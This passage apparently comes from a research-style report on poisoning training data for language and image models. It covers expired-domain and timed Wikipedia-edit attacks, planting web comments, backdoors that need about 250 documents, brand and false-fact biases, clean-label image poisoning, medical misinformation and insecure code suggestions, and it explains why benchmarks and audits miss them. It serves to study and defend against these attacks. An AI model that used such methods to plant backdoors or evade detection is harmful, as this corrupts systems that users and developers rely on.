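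Suppose 1,000 of a lender's borrowers make more than 50 calls a week and 900 of them repay, so its model favours frequent callers. People learn this, and 500 who would not otherwise qualify start making that many calls, but only 200 of them repay. This is only evasion until the lender retrains the model. The training data then includes 1,500 frequent callers, of whom 1,100 repaid, or 73% instead of 90%. The new model scores frequent callers lower, and people who always made that many calls find it harder to borrow.

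These borrowers have corrupted the training data, but they have not poisoned it in the strict sense. They wanted loans, and the new model is worse for them as well. It would be poisoning if a rival lender had paid them to call often and default, so that the model would reject good customers. It would also be poisoning if fraudsters repaid small loans while using their phones in some unusual way, so that the next model would count that pattern in their favor when they applied for large ones. The records might look much the same in each case. Gaming differs from poisoning in its purpose, which the operator can't see in the data.

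Honest adaptation differs from both because the new data are accurate. A borrower who starts paying her bills on time to improve her score has become a safer borrower, and the lender can train on her record without harm. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that gets students to study. The companies in Cao's study seem to have adapted both honestly and dishonestly. A filing that software can process easily is useful to honest investors, but replacing a listed negative word when the news is just as bad is an attempt to mislead them. Sometimes an operator can't tell whether an adaptation is honest. In one survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile-money accounts. A higher balance shows that someone is better able to repay only if they saved the money, rather than borrowing it from a cousin for a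 week.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) describe a wider class of problems, called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives, whether or not anyone is gaming it. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up. Once people start using a model with settings θ, the resulting data, D(θ), depend on those settings. An operator who retrains on D(θ) gets new settings, which change the data again. If the settings eventually stop changing, the model fits the data that its own use produces. Strategic classification is the special case in which the data change because each person chooses x′ for her own benefit. Neither theory assumes that anyone wants a corrupted model, as a poisoner does.

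Repeated retraining may never produce a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues trained the rules in their experiment on ordinary phone use, so they used a simulation to study retraining on gamed data. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data, but 4,198 once people responded to it. After the researchers retrained it on the gamed data, its error was 1.90 on that data but 1,491 in use. The next version's error in use was above 4,200, and the errors were still swinging up and down after a thousand rounds. An operator who tested each version on the latest data would have thought every time that the problem was solved. The rule designed to anticipate gaming had an error of only 6.86 in use. The researchers chose the conditions to show how severe the problem can be, so these results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in real systems.

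### Secrecy and openness

The Kenyan results seem to favour secrecy, since participants who did not know the formula mostly failed to exploit it. Many companies already keep their rules secret and periodically retrain them. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and the researchers avoided giving anyone a secret challenge after showing them the formula for the same target (online appendix, 2026). Real attackers can take longer and share what they learn. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months. He worked out what the lender was looking for, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

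Operators find it even harder to hide that they use a model. Applicants notice when a lender answers in seconds, and authors may recognise a machine-written review by its vague remarks. Secrecy also harms honest people, who can't challenge a decision if they don't know how the operator made it. The EU's data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions.

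Publishing training data raises a similar problem. An attacker can see which websites the dataset draws on and check whether his planted text got in, but auditors can also search for that text, count the copies and warn everyone who uses the dataset. Keeping the dataset private probably hinders outside auditors more than attackers, because auditors can't search it at all, while an attacker can still plant text on websites the developer is likely to use, even if he can't confirm that it was included.

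The EU has chosen partial openness in its AI Act, which requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Companies must name the main public datasets they used, list the web domains from which they scraped the most content, and disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with their products. An attacker could have guessed many of the largest domains, but would learn more from the disclosure about user data, which is hard to judge from outside. The summary gives auditors less than they need, because they can't use a list of domains to look for a particular planted page. A developer could help them more, at little risk, by letting them search the full dataset in confidence while keeping the date of its next data collection private.

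## How poisoned data gets into a training set, and what that costs

An attacker who knows which websites a developer collects from still has to get poisoned material into the dataset. Most research on poisoning skipped this step by assuming the attacker could already change part of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get that access, and found one way to poison image datasets and another to poison copies of Wikipedia.

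### Expired domains and timed edits

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone training on it downloads the pictures from those addresses. Publishing only the list avoids storage costs and copyright problems, but the pictures can change after the list is published. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, whoever buys the name next decides which pictures the addresses on that site return.

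All ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined included pictures hosted on expired domains that were for sale. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. Older datasets had more expired domains, but even COYO-700M, released during the study, was vulnerable from its first day because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message instead of a picture, and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified their chosen picture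 in 60% of trials. When they instead tried to make an image generator's safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, in the form of domains that had changed owner and now returned different pictures. In one dataset they found a single such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

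Wikipedia is harder to poison because its editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. But developers train on a downloaded snapshot of the site, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. A false edit made just before the snapshot copies an article will stay in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict to within about an hour when the snapshot would copy an article, and that about 32% of reversals took longer than that. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They calculated this from past editing records, without making any edits themselves. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who vandalised articles on that scale, so the estimate is more useful for judging a small attack than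 a large one.

The researchers warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the ten datasets now include a hash for each picture, which is a short code calculated from the file. The most popular download tool can now reject any picture whose hash doesn't match, if the user turns the check on. The check stops the expired-domain attack but also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash, because websites resize and re-encode their images. Three large datasets released after the warning have no hashes.

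The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either.

These two routes matter less for today's language models than the $60 price suggests. Developers get most of their text from archives such as Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't change the archived copy. Wikipedia also makes up much less of the training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words Google used to train BERT, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for training language models.

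### From a web comment to the training set

To influence a dataset collected from the whole web, an attacker needs a way to put text on many websites he doesn't own. Comment sections are an obvious choice, since spammers have used them for years. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities of the steps a comment has to pass:

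inclusion probability = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if outsiders can add text to it. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them.

A comment is captured if it remains after software reduces the page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. To test this without posting on real websites, the researchers took archived pages and replaced the comments with short questions and answers of their own. The software kept 71.9% of these replacements.

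The page must then pass the filters that developers use to remove bad text. The researchers used the filters from Dolma 3. Only 28.8% of the pages passed the first set of rules, which cover things such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the text was in English, and 47.1% of the remaining pages passed a quality test. Multiplying these three gives 5.5%. The whole calculation is

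0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. If each attempt cost the shoe seller one cent, which is an invented price, he would spend about $1,900.

Most of those attempts would fail at once, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. He would post about 6,300 comments, and roughly one in 25 of them would reach the training set.

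The true number of attempts is probably higher. Graf and colleagues counted every page with comments as injectable, but only 23% of a larger sample of comment pages accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker who could use only those pages would need about 820,000 attempts. The researchers also edited archived pages, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators, which might remove a comment before anyone collects the page. Other developers may also filter their data more strictly than the makers of Dolma 3.

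Writing better comments does little to improve the attacker's odds. The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This also means the filters offer little protection against false but well-written comments, such as one claiming there is no gravity in Australia, which passed every filter.

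Advertisements don't work as a way to get poisoned text into training data, even though anyone can pay to have one appear on thousands of other people's web pages. In archived pages, the researchers found over a million advertising slots but no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when someone opens the page in a browser. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a browser and let the advertisements load, most appeared in separate frames that text-collecting software can't read, and none of the text it could read came from an advertiser.

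Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this to pages containing different kinds of poison:

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
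| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. Rewriting seems to defend well against backdoors that depend on strange strings of text, but poorly against poisoned text that expresses ordinary opinions.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

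The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be much harder to poison, because developers train them on more data.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The smallest had 600 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and the largest 13 billion. Larger models generally got more training text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally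 until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents had much the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest, though they made up a share of its training tokens about 20 times smaller (0.00016%, compared with 0.0035%). Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean data.

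They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Whether they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time.

This matters for the payoff formula because the most widely used models tend to be large and trained on a lot of data. The shoe seller needed 40 million decisions to recover his $2,000. If he attacked a model with 20 times as much training data and had to supply the same share of it, his costs would rise to $40,000 and his break-even reliance to 800 million decisions. If he needs only the same number of documents, neither figure changes, no matter how many more people use the larger model. A bigger collection of web pages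 also gives him more places to plant his text.

The result has important limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but does little to help someone sell shoes, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models are thought to have. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments in Graf's study averaged 37.5 words. It is therefore unclear whether 250 comments would be enough, even for gibberish, and 190,000 attempts may well be too few.

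Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean data, the German backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced the poison. They then fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, as a simple stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

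That training taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Developers can do the same for harmful requests, because they know in advance that the model should refuse them, but they can't train against every brand preference someone might plant. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, although those backdoors were not planted during pretraining. These experiments don't show whether a backdoor planted in a leading model's pretraining data would last until the model is released.

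### Teaching a model to prefer a brand

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to what the shoe seller wants. They wrote questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models on some of these and held out 20 per pair for testing. In each test, they compared two answers that were identical except for the swapped names, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. A model with no preference would choose the favoured brand about 50% of the time.

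They trained models of five sizes, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, a step called instruction tuning. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the model's preference for the favoured brand, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
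|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The poison clearly worked before instruction tuning. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, the largest model chose the favoured brand 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the largest kept 14%. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept 18% and 21%.

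The effects that remain after tuning in the two largest models are so small that they may be partly chance. In both models, the highest dose of poison then had a smaller effect than the middle one, which would be odd if the figures were precise. The results in the table come from poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels, the poison was almost as effective before tuning, but after tuning it had no effect on the largest model.

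A preference of two or three percentage points could still be worth money. The shoe seller assumed that the poison affected one in every 10,000 decisions. If one decision in 100 is a choice between his shoes and a rival's, and poisoning moves 2.3% of those choices his way, it affects about one decision in 4,300, more than twice as many as he assumed. But Graf and colleagues measured which answer a model assigned a higher probability, not which product it recommended in conversation, and a small shift in those probabilities may have no effect on its recommendations.

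He would also need far more than 250 comments to reproduce even the lowest dose, 0.001% of training tokens, in the largest model. The researchers trained that model on about 52 billion tokens, or about 40 per parameter. The dose would therefore be 520,000 tokens, which is about 10,000 comments at roughly 50 tokens each. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, he would have to try nearly 8 million pages. At a cent each, this would cost almost $80,000, and instruction tuning might then remove most of the poison's effect.

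### When the share matters

Older theory, in which an attacker's success depends on his share of the data, seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of people who change their own data together to influence a company's model. The researchers had in mind freelancers who want a job platform to treat them better, but the same mathematics applies to criminals.

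Suppose a group makes up a fraction α of all the people in the training data. Its members add a signal to their résumés, such as an unusual word, and label those résumés as showing a particular skill. They succeed if the trained model assigns that skill to anyone whose résumé contains the signal. If S is the share of people for whom this works, then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that contain the signal anyway. Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to some other label, and is at most 1. In the last term, ε is how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier.

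Take the worst case for the group, in which Δ = 1, and assume a perfect model, so that ε = 0. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the signal and the group makes up 0.1% of the data, the formula gives

1 − (0.999/0.001) × 0.0001 = 0.90

so the signal works for at least 90% of people. In a dataset of 30,000 résumés, the group needs 30 members. In a dataset of 3 million, it needs 3,000. Here the share matters, and a larger dataset does make the attack harder.

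This is because more ordinary résumés contain the signal in the larger dataset, about 300 compared with about three in the smaller one. In both cases the group needs roughly ten times as many résumés as there are ordinary ones with the signal. If it chooses a made-up word that nobody else uses, ξ is zero and there are no ordinary résumés to outweigh, however large the dataset. Souly's backdoors relied on phrases that rarely occur in ordinary text, so it makes sense that extra clean data made little difference.

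The formula can't give the minimum number of examples, though. With ξ and ε at zero, it implies that a single altered résumé would be enough, because it assumes the company's model learns everything there is to learn from the data. Real models need some repetition, which is presumably why 100 documents failed in Souly's experiment and 250 worked.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify ten skills. When they could change both the résumé and its label, fewer than 100 altered résumés gave nearly perfect success. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. This second case resembles that of someone who buys expired domains and can change the pictures but not their captions. The signal's position in the résumé made little difference, as long as the signal was unique.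 When they scrambled some of the other labels, which made the ordinary data less informative, they needed fewer altered résumés.

Later work keeps the same structure. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), the success of a group of n people among N is limited by a term proportional to (N − n)/N, the share of people outside the group. The signal is easier to plant if the label the group wants is already common among people who have that signal. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups acting at once, and each group's share of the data still matters.

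Brand preferences fall between a made-up word and a common one, because people do write about Citroën and Renault. Graf's results roughly test whether the amount of poison or its share of the data matters more for them. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% rate and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% rate were both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 tokens of poison, though poison made up a ten times larger share of the smaller model's data. The effects before tuning were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, which suggests that the amount matters more. But the same comparison between the 150-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 600,000 and 520,000 tokens of poison, gives 16.0 and 11.2 points. The larger model's slightly smaller amount of poison probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so the extra clean data may have diluted the effect somewhat.

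If so, the amount of poisoned text needed to plant an opinion depends on how much people already write about the subject. Promoting a shoe brand that hardly anyone mentions online would take fairly little, even as training sets grow. Changing what a model learns about Nike would require outweighing a great deal of ordinary text, and more of it each time the developer collected a larger share of the web.

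## What subtle poisoning looks like and why tests miss it

The shoe seller earns money from the poison only while the operator keeps using the model, so he has good reason not to draw attention to it. Suppose shoppers follow the assistant in 10 million decisions a month, and the seller earns $5 from each one he affects. An attack that affects one decision in 1,000 would bring in $50,000 a month. But if shoppers complain and the operator withdraws the model after two weeks, the seller makes only about $25,000. An attack that affects one decision in 10,000 would bring in just $5,000 a month, but that adds up to $60,000 if nobody notices for a year.

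A protester may want the model to fail in public, but even an attacker who means to harm someone often needs it to keep working. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants a spam filter to reject a competitor's email. She doesn't want to make the filter useless or alert its owner, who could then replace it.

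Poisoning is subtle when a person who checks a poisoned item sees nothing wrong with it, the model's overall accuracy hardly changes, and the altered outputs are plausible enough that the people who receive them have no reason to complain. The first two criteria resemble measures in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which found that researchers use the word "stealthiness" inconsistently. Some mean that the poison is hard to detect, others that there is little of it. Even a small amount of poison can be easy to detect. The gibberish backdoor in Souly's experiments took only 250 documents, but anyone who opened one would have seen several hundred random tokens.

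### Altered pictures with correct labels

An attacker who labels a dog "parrot" leaves a mistake that any reviewer can see. Shafahi and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison training data without using wrong labels. Suppose he wants a classifier to call a particular photograph of a fish a dog. He alters an ordinary picture of a dog so slightly that a person still sees a dog and labels it correctly, but to the classifier the altered picture closely resembles the fish.

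A neural network converts each picture x into a list of numbers, f(x), called its features, and classifies the picture by them. If t is the fish and b is the original dog, the attacker looks for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the network's features for x are close to those of the fish, the second is small when x looks like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. During training, the network learns to classify the altered picture as a dog by shifting the boundary between dogs and fish. This puts the real fish, whose features are close to those of the altered picture, on the dog side.

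The researchers tested this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one altered picture. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target picture, and the network always misclassified the target, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on the other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

The perfect score depended largely on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to learn from, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible. The attacker also had to know the pretrained network, though not the other training pictures. When the researchers retrained every layer, a single altered picture no longer worked, because the network learned new features that distinguished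 the picture from the target. With about 50 altered pictures, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

Later researchers removed some of these limits. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) described altered pictures designed to work on networks the attacker has never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success against networks trained from scratch. *CBV* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle both pictures and text. In its scenario, the attacker publishes a dataset of innocent-looking examples and waits for developers to download it.

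However, according to *PoiCGAN* (2026), correctly labelled poison typically does not achieve high success rates because its features are not distinct enough for the model to learn them well. An attacker who makes poisoned images less suspicious may therefore need more of them or have to accept a lower chance of success.

### False medical claims

Pretraining text has no labels to get right, so poisoned text only has to read like the rest of the web. Alber and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's leader is a neurosurgeon, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. They inserted false medical text written by a language model. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically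 harmful output.

The researchers then tested the poisoned models on the most popular open-source medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found no sign of the poisoning. This is probably because the benchmarks draw from all of medicine and mostly use exam-style questions with fixed answers. A model can do well on them and still give bad advice on a few subjects when a patient asks an open-ended question.

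Some of the poison in this study was obvious, such as a fabricated paper on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, which any surgeon would reject. A slightly wrong dose would be harder to spot. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's code, where visitors don't see them but a data collector might still pick them up. This hides the poison from the website's visitors more than from the developer, who could find it by reading the collected text.

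The team proposed checking each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. In a simulation, the check flagged 91.9% of the malicious content, missing about one item in 12. That figure doesn't show how often the check would flag good answers by mistake.

An independent study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025), found the same pattern when the poison was in fine-tuning data. The poisoned models gave more harmful recommendations, but their scores on public medical benchmarks stayed about the same. This attack would be harder for an outsider, since developers choose their fine-tuning data more carefully than the web pages they train on.

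*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* helps explain why the scores hold up, although it covers an attack on a model's weights rather than its training data. Researchers directly changed 1.1% of the weights and tested the method with 1,025 false biomedical facts. The model repeated the false facts but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A model's knowledge of one fact is apparently separate enough from the rest for an attacker to change it alone.

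### Preferences and beliefs

Unlike a false medical claim, which a doctor could check, a preference for one brand of printer may not contradict any fact. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested both kinds of change. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and picked a favourite from each pair at random. They also chose 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller, and always picked the wrong answer.

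The researchers wrote 50 questions for each pair, using 40 in the poison and keeping ten for testing. They then trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They turned these models into chatbots by training them first on good example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. To test a model, they checked which of two opposing answers it gave a higher probability.

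The bias survived both steps, for products as well as facts. Unlike a backdoor, it needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. When the researchers asked whether Texas was bigger than California, the largest model answered no and supported this with areas for both states. Texas is actually over 60% larger. Someone who didn't know that would find nothing odd in the answer, and the precise figures might reassure them.

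The researchers also ran eight standard benchmarks and found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models. Backdoored models likewise showed signs of poisoning only when the trigger appeared. Without it, a model trained to produce gibberish did so no more often than a clean one.

An attacker could draw only limited lessons from these results, because Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after the chatbot training, which is a low bar. Their models were also undertrained, having seen about 5% of the data normally used for that design, and the largest averaged 51% on the benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. The much-quoted attack that succeeded with 0.001% of the data made models produce gibberish rather than changing the beliefs they expressed.

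The 0.1% dose is also large. The researchers argued that an attacker could reach it through Wikipedia alone, since Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their data and Carlini estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of it. That would poison up to 0.27% of the data. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%, less than a twentieth of the dose.

The poison would also stand out on a normal web page, because it consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, with the markers that chatbots use. The researchers expected the belief poison to pass most filters because it was readable English, but they did not test this. The study is strong evidence that a poisoned model can keep its overall accuracy and produce plausible altered outputs, but much weaker evidence that the poison itself would escape notice.

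*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) studied models that keep training on new text after their first pretraining. The researchers mixed true and false versions of the same facts in different proportions. When at least half of the items were false, over 55% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong, without a broad fall in performance. They call this "moderate" poisoning, but few attackers could write half of the training text about a well-known fact. Reaching that share is more realistic for an obscure subject or a small batch of updates.

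The damage in their study spread to some commonsense reasoning, while results on tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) stayed largely the same. An operator who ran only the alignment tests could miss a change that a reasoning test might have caught. The false beliefs also carried over only partly into other languages, so an operator might find a discrepancy by asking the same question in two languages.

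### Insecure code suggestions

Programmers often accept code that a model suggests, and a small flaw in that code can let an attacker into the finished program. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes how its researchers poisoned models that complete lines of code. These models learned from 2,800 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Developers of such models often choose projects by how many stars users have given them. About 600 stars put a project among the 5,000 most popular in the programming language Python, and some online services claim to sell stars.

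The researchers wanted the model to make three bad suggestions. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still look identical once encrypted. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was using too few rounds of scrambling when turning a password into an encryption key. Programmers already make all three mistakes. The researchers chose suggestions that would look plausible in context but create a serious weakness if accepted.

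They added at least 800 poisoned files to the training data and trained the models from scratch. The table shows how often a model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gave the insecure choice as its first suggestion.

| Insecure choice | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SSLv3 protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| Too few password rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% |

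The attack was less reliable on a second type of model, Pythia. It made SSLv3 the first suggestion in 39.5% of cases, but never made ECB the first suggestion.

Poisoning barely changed overall accuracy, usually measured by how often the programmer's actual choice was among the model's top five suggestions. This figure was 92.7% for the clean GPT-2 model and between 92.6% and 92.9% for the poisoned ones. But when Schuster and colleagues looked only at other code that used the same encryption and connection tools, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for one tool and from 41% to 29% for the other. An operator who tested security-related code separately would have had some warning, though they might not have known that poisoning was the cause.

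The researchers also tried to affect only one project's programmers, by teaching the model to make the bad suggestion in files containing text typical of that project. This worked less precisely. ECB became GPT-2's first suggestion in 49.5% of cases in the targeted projects, but also in 22% of cases elsewhere, which gives many more people a chance to notice.

The poisoned files were valid code but did not have to work, since nobody runs a training file. A single project containing all of them would be bigger than about 98.5% of the others. But projects of that size supplied about 42% of the training code, so a developer could not discard them without losing much of the data. An attacker could also spread the files over several projects.

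These are small models from 2020, and today's coding models learn from far more data and go through more training afterwards. The possible harm has also grown, because many models now act as agents, which carry out tasks without waiting for a person to accept each suggestion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier work on poisoned pretraining data measured only what chatbots wrote. It examines whether such poison can survive an agent's whole training and make the agent take a harmful action.

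### Why a random test misses a narrow change

If poison affects a share s of inputs, a test with n randomly chosen inputs contains at least one affected input with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the poison affects one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including an affected one. About nine tests in ten would include none, and the operator could not find the poison however carefully he studied the results. He would need to test about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

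A test can include an affected input and still miss the poisoning. A model that normally gets 5% of answers wrong will make about 50 errors in 1,000 items, and by chance alone the number will often be anywhere from 43 to 57. If the poison makes it 51, nobody will look for a special cause. In Shafahi's experiment, when the attack succeeded on one picture, accuracy on the 1,099 test pictures fell by 0.09 percentage points. An operator would have to examine the errors one by one, and even then a confident mistake about a fish caused by poisoning would look like an ordinary error.

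When a question asks for a preference, it may not even be clear that the model has made an error. If a test asks which of two good pairs of shoes to buy, there is no correct answer. The operator could look for a pattern across many similar questions, but only if he had already thought to test the favored brand.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use. A standard benchmark may contain no questions about shoes, in which case s is zero on the test, however large it is in real use. A backdoor with an unusual trigger is hard to detect for a similar reason, since a random test will almost never include the trigger. Running more of the same tests doesn't help in either case.

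### What an audit of the data would find

The operator could look for poison in the training data instead. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents and 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough for Souly's backdoor. If reviewers read a million documents chosen at random, they can expect to come across 0.25 poisoned ones, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

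or about 22%. At a minute per document, this would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. For a 95% chance, the reviewers would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take roughly a century.

A reviewer must still recognise a poisoned document when he sees it. He would probably notice a page of random characters. If he recognises only one poisoned document in ten because the rest read like ordinary text, the chance that the million-document audit finds any falls from 22% to about 2.5%.

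Creating a brand preference seems to take many more documents, which makes the poison easier to come across but not necessarily easier to recognise. If the shoe seller gets 10,000 comments into the same dataset, an audit of a million documents will contain about ten of them. In each, someone calls the shoes comfortable, as people do in plenty of honest comments. The ten are suspicious only when compared with each other, and a reviewer reading a million unrelated documents has little reason to compare them.

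An attacker can poison training data by deleting text. If a company got unfavourable reviews of its shoes taken down before a developer collected the data, every remaining document would be genuine, and an audit wouldn't find the missing reviews. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all research on poisoning is about attackers who add or replace text rather than delete it.

### Telling poison from ordinary mistakes

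An operator who finds a suspicious output may still be unable to tell whether anyone caused it on purpose. Schuster's clean GPT-2 model listed ECB among its top five suggestions in every test case, and SSLv3 in 91% of them. It had learned from real programmers, who sometimes use outdated or insecure settings. Two of the three projects the researchers chose for case studies had cryptographic mistakes of their own. One insecure suggestion is therefore almost no evidence of poisoning.

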